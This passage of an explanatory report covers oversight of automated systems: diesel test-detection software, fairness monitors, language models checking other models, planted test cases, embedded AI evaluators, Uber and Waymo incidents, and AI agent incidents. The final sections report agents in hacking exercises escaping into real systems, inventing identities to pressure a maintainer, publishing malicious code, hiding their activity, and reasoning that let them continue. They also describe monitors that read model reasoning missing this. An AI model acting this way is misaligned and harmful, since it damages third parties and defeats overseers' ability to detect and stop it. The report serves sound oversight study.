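A monitor that reads only an AI agent's own account of its work will not detect a deletion that the agent leaves out. A monitor on the database server records the deletion whether or not the agent reports it.

### The diesel emissions scandal

A system can also follow a rule where it is measured and break it elsewhere. For more than ten years, millions of diesel cars carried illegal software that turned off emission cleaning outside the conditions of the official test. Biewer and colleagues explain that engineers could easily program the software to recognise the test because there was only one, precisely defined, in which the car follows a set speed profile on a rolling road. They use the term "software doping" for hidden functions like this that work against the user's interest. The test equipment worked, but the violation went undetected because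 the authorities did not measure emissions under any other conditions.

Software doping analysis looks for such behaviour from the outside, without access to the program. It relies on the idea that small departures from the test should not make a car much dirtier. The analysis has five steps:

1. Take the official test as the standard. For these cars it was the New European Driving Cycle, a list of 1,180 speeds, one for each second, together with the nitrogen oxides the car emits while following it.
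2. Decide which other speed profiles count as close. Biewer and colleagues allowed the speed to differ from the test by up to 15 km/h at any moment.
3. Decide how much the emissions may differ. They used the allowance that European road tests grant on top of the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, which was 88 mg/km for cars admitted by 2020 and 40 mg/km for later ones.
4. Search the nearby profiles for the one with the smallest margin, meaning the tolerance minus the difference in emissions.
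5. Drive that profile on a rolling road and measure what the car emits.

There are far too many nearby profiles to try them all, so the search algorithm changes a profile at random and keeps the change if the margin shrinks. If the margin grows, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−β × growth), where the analyst sets β. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a profile that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall.

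A search takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, and each real test would occupy a car and a laboratory for 20 minutes or more. Biewer and colleagues instead recorded road trips in two Audi A6 diesels and predicted the emissions at each speed and acceleration by averaging those recorded at similar speeds and accelerations. The table gives the results in mg/km.

| | Car admitted in 2020 | Successor admitted in 2021 |
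|---|---|---|
| Predicted emissions on the official test | 86 | 9 |
| Tolerance | 88 | 40 |
| Limit for nearby profiles | 174 | 49 |
| Worst nearby profile found | 182 | 11 |
| Margin | −8 | 38 |

The older car is predicted to exceed its limit by 8 mg/km. Biewer and colleagues left the fifth step to future work, so this result is a reason to test the car but does not show that it is doped. The recordings came from the cars' own diagnosis ports, another case of shared sensors. If a manufacturer's software falsified those readings, the analysis would contain the same error, but measurements from a probe in the exhaust pipe would not.

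A confirmed excess would not prove intent either, because an engine may emit more at higher speeds for reasons unrelated to cheating. Since the method compares each car only with itself, a car that emitted 500 mg/km on every profile would pass, though the ordinary legal limit would catch it. Regulators have since added tests on public roads, where a car's software cannot detect the test by matching a fixed speed profile.

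### Comparing applicants with invented ones

Biewer and colleagues extend the comparison to systems that score people, such as applicants for a job or a university place. Their constraint is that similar people should get similar scores:

difference in scores ≤ f(difference between the applicants)

The function f sets the largest gap in scores that a given difference between two applicants can justify. For each real applicant, the monitor generates similar fictional ones and searches for one whose score differs by more than f allows. It then shows the overseer the fictional applicant and a fairness score, which is negative if the gap is too large.

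In one of their illustrations, a hiring program combines five marks into an overall score. Two candidates have identical marks except for skills, where one has 0.20 and the other 0.13, and the program scores them 0.67 and 0.49. On the scale chosen for the example, the candidates differ by 0.031, and f allows a gap of 0.126. The actual gap is 0.18, so the fairness score is

(0.126 − 0.18) / 0.126 ≈ −0.43

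In other words, the gap is 43% larger than allowed.

In a second illustration, a university employee oversees the scoring of 4,096 applicants, and the monitor flags three. One received a low score, but an invented applicant who differs only in coming from the university ranked one place below received a far higher one. The employee discovers that most students at the real applicant's university are people of colour, which points to possible racial discrimination. Another flagged applicant had been scored too generously. The numbers are invented, and Biewer and colleagues had not yet tested the monitor with real overseers.

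Many constraints, such as a ban on discrimination, are hard to formalise. Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases similarly, without a justifying reason. They consider it largely impossible to formalise how reasons are weighed, so they leave the verdict to a person. Someone still has to choose f and a measure of similarity, for which they offer no defaults. An engineer who measures similarity by grades and university rank has already decided that those should count. A rule such as "treat customers with respect" is even harder to formalise, because there is no obvious way to measure respect. The engineer can formalise only part of it, for example by forbidding more than two payment reminders a day.

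A negative score from the monitor proves that the system broke the chosen rule, but a positive score means only that the search found no counterexample in the time it had. The monitor compares individuals, so it can miss unequal treatment of whole groups. Biewer and colleagues also warn that applicants who saw their own results could copy details from a better-scored invented applicant.

### Language models as overseers

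When rules are written in ordinary language, organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work. The checking model often receives a trace, the first model's account of the steps it took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether longer traces change the checker's sensitivity or only its response criterion.

Five language models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and half of the recommendations failed to meet one of them. Customer reviews served as evidence, and one always revealed any error. According to the longest traces, the first model had checked every requirement and then rechecked the decisive one. The table covers the condition in which the reviews did not name the restaurant.

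| Trace | Errors rejected | Correct work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a second check claimed | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The checkers rejected almost every error whatever the trace, although practitioners worry that a confident trace will lull checkers into accepting errors. They also rejected more correct work as traces became more detailed. Sensitivity (d') changed little while the criterion (c) fell, meaning that the checkers needed less evidence to reject a recommendation. The rise in d' from 2.42 to 2.68 is uncertain because it depends largely on about four missed errors out of 285 without a trace and none with the longest trace. The change in criterion is well supported, but the experiment was too easy to show whether sensitivity stayed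 exactly the same.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Two Anthropic models changed only slightly, whereas a Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Its confidence scores did not help identify the mistakes, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

The checker's stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. When Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, this reason disappeared and the Qwen model's false-alarm rate with the longest trace fell from 96% to 65%. With labels, three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the traces grew. Chen and colleagues recommend labelling evidence and, for susceptible models, removing or shortening the trace before the checker receives it.

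If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, a language model with a 60% false-alarm rate would raise about 59 false alarms for every real error. That would limit its value as a complement to people, who mostly erred by accepting too much in the experiments on AI-assisted work. The model's high hit rate also doesn't show how well it would detect silent violations, because it was given the evidence of every error.

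### Planted test cases

Chen and colleagues could calculate hit rates because they had planted the errors. In ordinary service, nobody knows how many violations a supervisor has missed. Airports deal with this problem in baggage screening by adding X-ray images of weapons to the scans of real bags. If the screener reports the weapon, the software displays a message that it was a test, and otherwise it records a miss.

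Suppose a supervisor catches 41 of 50 planted violations. The estimated hit rate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 90%. If the supervisor also reported 12 real violations in the same period, there were probably about 15 in total (12 / 0.82), of which about three went unnoticed. This estimate assumes that the planted violations are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimated hit rate will be too high and the estimate of missed violations too low.

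Planting test cases also makes violations less rare for the supervisor. If one case in 1,000 is a real violation and one in every 100 is planted, the supervisor sees 11 violations per 1,000 cases instead of one. Given the low-prevalence effect, this may help them catch more of the real ones, but the measured hit rate then applies only while the planting continues. At that rate of planting, collecting results from 50 planted cases takes 5,000 cases.

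A planted case can test the display as well as the person. The warehouse manager could send the robot down aisle 7 at night, when nobody works there. The log would show only a pick-up and a drop-off, so no supervisor would report the violation, and their shared failure would point to the missing sensor. Such a test takes little effort and can reveal that a kind of violation is silent, as long as someone thinks of trying it.

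The test must not cause the harm it imitates. To test the supervisor of an AI agent, the employer can plant a false entry in the log or let the agent delete copied files. The employer must make sure that a supervisor who raises the alarm does not shut down a real service. Supervisors may also learn to recognise planted cases, for instance if the same few examples are reused.

### Who acts on the alarm

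A person must still act on an alarm, unless a backup controller does so automatically. According to Gaube and colleagues, that person needs, among other things, authority, skill, willingness to take the risk, and coordination with others who share the job. Intervening may take effort, cost money or damage the company's reputation. An operator who loses an hour's production at every shutdown has good reason to hesitate if most alarms are false.

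After runtime assurance switches a system to its backup controller, someone still has to find out why the backup took over and whether the main controller can safely resume, but they don't have to do so in a hurry.

One remedy is to decide in advance who answers each kind of alarm, what they may do without asking permission, and what happens if nobody responds. For example, an AI agent could pause if nobody answers within ten minutes. This changes human-on-the-loop oversight to human-in-the-loop for cases the monitor flags as suspicious, without requiring approval for everything else.

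### Evaluators inside AI companies

A company that runs its own monitors also decides what they check and who hears about the results. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its employees, so they can verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

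Outside testers have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Models may also recognise that they are being evaluated, which is the same problem as with the diesel cars that recognised the official test.

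In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce has six weeks on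 site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These terms are narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because a report that found no violations would mean little to readers who did not know which records the evaluators could examine.

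Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also states, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. Even without payment, an evaluator that needs a company's permission for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the evaluators gain epistemic access but very little causal power, since they can publish a finding but cannot stop a training run.

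Redactions can limit what outside inspectors publish, as they did in METR's November 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The report concerned the pace of research rather than a broken rule, but evidence of a violation could also be commercially sensitive.

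A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted material could help other AI developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason to keep the material from the public did not justify withholding it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

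## Crash investigations and traffic records of automated vehicles

An automated car drives where other people can see it, whereas outside evaluators can read an AI company's records only with the company's consent. After a serious crash, investigators can also compare the car's data with video, phone records and the road. They did so in detail after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

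### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel. She was supposed to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing her.

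| Seconds before impact | What the driving system registered | Signal to the operator | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Nothing yet | None | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | By turns an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, all outside the car's path | None | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the lane, which the car could steer around | None | Kept looking down |
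| 1.2 | A bicycle directly ahead, and an emergency | None | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | A collision still ahead | Audible alert | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | Operator taking control | None | Turned the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The sensors worked, but whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she walked across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

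Once the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary braking, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to stop the car. According to the police, the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. From its approximate speed of 72 km/h, it needed 22 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. If an operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, she has to notice the pedestrian at least 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time.

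The operator therefore could rely only on her eyesight. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for the full 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a second check, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

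### Who supervised the operator

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of her time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the route. But streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the tablet logged no input from her around the time of the crash.

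Using a phone at the wheel was a constraint violation for which Uber could dismiss an operator. The camera recorded where this operator was looking, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but it usually reviewed video only after someone reported a possible infraction. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance.

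In autumn 2017, Uber had also removed the second employee who sat in the passenger seat of its test cars and noted unusual events. The change let the company run more cars. A second employee would probably have noticed the operator watching a television programme, and could also have watched the road.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. It described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of such complacency, which implies that Uber should have expected the distraction. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

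Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the bus, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation 25 days later because of a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents.

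The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

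Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have automatic cameras to catch passing vehicles, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. Austin's higher count therefore does not show that its children faced more danger. Koopman suggests that other school districts consider such cameras before robotaxis arrive.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, its cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus and drove on. The rule against obstructing buses had overridden the rule to wait for them, so a monitor that checked only for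 faulty sensors or crashed software would not have detected the violation.

According to the same filing, Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and that case also occurred on 22 September. The filing does not give a location, so it is unclear whether this was the car in Atlanta. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

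Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had begun updating its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions another on 1 December, when every car had the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, saying it believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers.

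### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came upon a school bus picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose staff answer a driverless vehicle's questions from a distance but don't drive it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

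Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved off, and nobody crashed. The human drivers' behaviour shows how common the offence is, but it does not excuse the Waymo car's violation. The car had stopped correctly and went on because a person gave it the wrong answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not describe what the agent could see. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the signals may have been unavailable on the agent's screen, or the agent may have missed or misread them. Each possibility would call for a different remedy. For example, better training would do little if the screen did not show the stop arms.

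### What remote agents can see and do

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control: the role of remote assistance* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo requires agents to have a driver's licence and checks their driving history, criminal record, drug use and colour vision.

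According to Waymo, its remote assistance agents do not watch the cars continuously and cannot steer or drive them. They respond when a car requests information, and the car can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle remotely. Sometimes someone has to move the car in person. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

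A car that wrongly calculates that it should drive on may never query the agent. If it does, its ability to reject a wrong answer may help little, because it sent the query when it had no reliable answer of its own. A more cautious design would keep the car stopped until both the agent and the car's sensors indicated that the bus had withdrawn its signals. This would cause some unnecessary waiting behind parked buses.

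Staff numbers give only a loose upper limit on how often the cars request help. If every request took one minute and agents never paused, 70 agents could answer 4,200 requests an hour. Waymo's cars together drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so they could send at most about one request every six miles on average, and possibly far fewer.

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to Waymo, Tesla and five other operators. All seven refused to say how often remote staff intervene, according to Markey's office (2026), which also found that the companies differed in their remote staff's location and qualifications and in connection delays. The frequency of intervention matters for safety as well as for the companies' claims of autonomy. Remote staff who answer hundreds of routine questions a day may tire, as reviewers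 of AI agents do, and if nearly every bus they are asked about is parked, they may come to expect the answer "No".

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff, and School Bus Fleet reports that a substantial share of Waymo's agents had no US driver's licence. Unfamiliarity with American school-bus rules could well be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the agent who gave the wrong answer in January was in Michigan.

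### The regulator returns to the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's software fix for school-bus incidents was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator is keeping the total confidential. A query is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

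The fix could have worked as intended and still left many violations, because it addressed only one cause, which was that cars gave priority to getting out of a bus's way. The car in January broke the same law because it had asked for advice and received a wrong answer. The regulator therefore has to sort the later incidents by cause to judge the fix, but count all of them to judge whether the cars now obey the law.

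Waymo also cites its wider safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as Axios reported. If the figure is right, it is a strong argument for the cars, but it measures harm, and a car that rarely crashes can still regularly break a rule. The regulator also learns of crashes and rule violations in different ways. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the investigation began with a crash report, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records, while the school-bus investigation began with a media report.

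### Construction zones and California's freeway order

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it dealt with planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

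On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It also gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

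In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counts this as the third time that Waymo kept operating after a quick fix, then had further incidents and a recall. The first two cases involved flooded roads and school buses. All three recalls followed prominent news stories. Koopman acknowledges that this doesn't prove the publicity caused the recalls, but he asks what other quick fixes have failed without being reported.

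The problem continued after the June fix, too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in an order dated 11 November and made public on 17 November. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety.

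Waymo then paused freeway driving in every market, although the order applied only to California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets. The California restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

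### Who noticed the violations

Much of the public evidence in the Waymo cases came from people or cameras outside the car. The table shows how five kinds of violation were discovered, including the Uber operator's phone use.

| Violation | Known source of detection | When someone responded | Evidence from outside the automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber operator's phone use | Investigators | After the fatal crash | Streaming records and operator-facing camera |
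| Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta | Media report | Federal investigation after 25 days | Video of the car |
| Waymo passing buses in Austin | Cameras on buses | Citations from late September 2025 | The cameras' recordings |
| Waymo entering closures in Phoenix | Not public | Company review 9 days after the first event | Closure signs and plans |
| Waymo entering closures in the Bay Area | Not public for most; social media video of one | Company review the next day | Video of the car |

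Some dates in the third column are later than the actual detection. Waymo may have known about the Atlanta car within hours, for example, but the first response it disclosed was a committee meeting. The table is also biased towards violations that outsiders could see, because Waymo does not publish everything its own monitoring finds.

A bus camera can detect violations that the car's software misses, because it checks for any vehicle that goes past while the stop arm is out. If the car's software mistakes an extended arm for a folded one, the car's log will record a lawful pass. The car's video may still reveal the mistake, but only if somebody has a reason to watch it, and a fleet that drives four million miles a week records far more video than people can review.

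Bystanders can notice only some violations. A passer-by can see a car go around a stopped school bus, and may know the rule. But nobody is likely to notice that a car braked slightly too late for a pedestrian who was never in danger, and no bystanders are there to see an AI agent open a forbidden file.

### Counting violations without counting encounters

To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, or with their own record before the fix, one has to know how often each encountered a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. Most incidents came after the fix, but without this number, one can't infer much from that about whether the fix helped. Suppose the cars encountered 1,000 stopped buses before the fix and illegally passed 10, then encountered 5,000 afterwards and illegally passed 15. The violation rate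 would have fallen from 1% to 0.3%, even though most violations came later. If they had encountered only 1,000 afterwards and passed the same 15, the rate would have risen to 1.5%.

Comparisons with human drivers are even less certain. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A different rough calculation gives the opposite result. School Bus Fleet cites a survey that put illegal passes of school buses in the United States at about 39.3 million in a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, which works out to about 12 illegal passes per million miles. Waymo knew of 12 citations over seven weeks in which its cars drove about two million miles a week, which is slightly less than one citation per million miles.

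This second comparison is unfair to human drivers, because the survey estimates all illegal passes and the Waymo figure counts only those that led to a citation. Miles are also a poor substitute for encounters with school buses, since a taxi fleet drives at night and on weekends, when the buses are not running. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, so neither supports a claim that the cars obey this law better or worse than people do.

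Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March has the same weakness. By the sampling formula, even 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that the cars illegally pass fewer than about one in 1,000 stopped school buses. Few school buses run during the summer holidays, which fall within this period, and an encounter counts towards the 3,000 only if a camera or a witness would have caught a violation.

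## Incident reports and usage studies of AI agents

An AI agent usually leaves a transcript, which records the commands it ran and, for many models, the reasoning it wrote before running them. Because no bystander sees an agent open a forbidden file, whether anyone discovers the violation depends on who reads the transcript and when.

### How people supervise agents at work

Until recently, most agents used in business took few steps before a person intervened. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 deployed systems. In 68% of them, the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people rather than automatic tests to judge the quality of the work. The 68% figure may already be out of date, because some test runs in 2026 lasted more than 30 hours with no person involved.

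*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With practice, people seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

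None of these figures measures how often users detect violations. A user may interrupt an agent because it broke a rule or misunderstood the request, or because the user had a better idea. Users could approve 93% of requests because that many are harmless, or because of approval fatigue.

### Three days in July

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the agents' full capabilities, the institute left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol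 took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt failed because a project maintainer, who did not work for the institute, properly reviewed the stranger's contribution and refused it.

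The institute's own staff discovered the agent's unsanctioned actions, which had begun on 25 July, on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They were reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The evaluation itself had no monitor. The agent's use of the anonymity network triggered the alarm, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

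OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after the institute did.

Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. UK AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits, but agents overstepped in runs with correct prompts too. The code-hosting platform GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, but the task did not include those terms. A runtime monitor given only the task's instructions would therefore have detected no violation.

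Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where the filters are on. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used them.

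### Seven runs in 481 million transcripts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

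Anthropic found the three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts it should have covered. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident dating from January. That incident went undetected for about seven months, and it might have taken longer to find if nobody outside the company had asked for the records.

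Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. An auditor who read a random 1% of the transcripts, nearly five million of them, would have had less than a 7% chance of seeing any of the seven. Only a targeted search could have worked, but it is hard to check how many incidents the search missed. It recovered all four known incidents, but a search that catches just 47% of incidents would still recover all four one time in 20. The known incidents were probably also the easiest to find again, because Anthropic knew what they looked like.

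Finding a violation in a transcript did not establish what kind of violation it was. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with changed evidence about whether the systems were real. When the evidence that they were real was clearer, the model conceded that it might do harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the company should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

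A monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents, and its new ones, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Like a safety monitor that uses the robot's own camera, they relied on information from the system they were checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that instead watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

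### A false tip to the police

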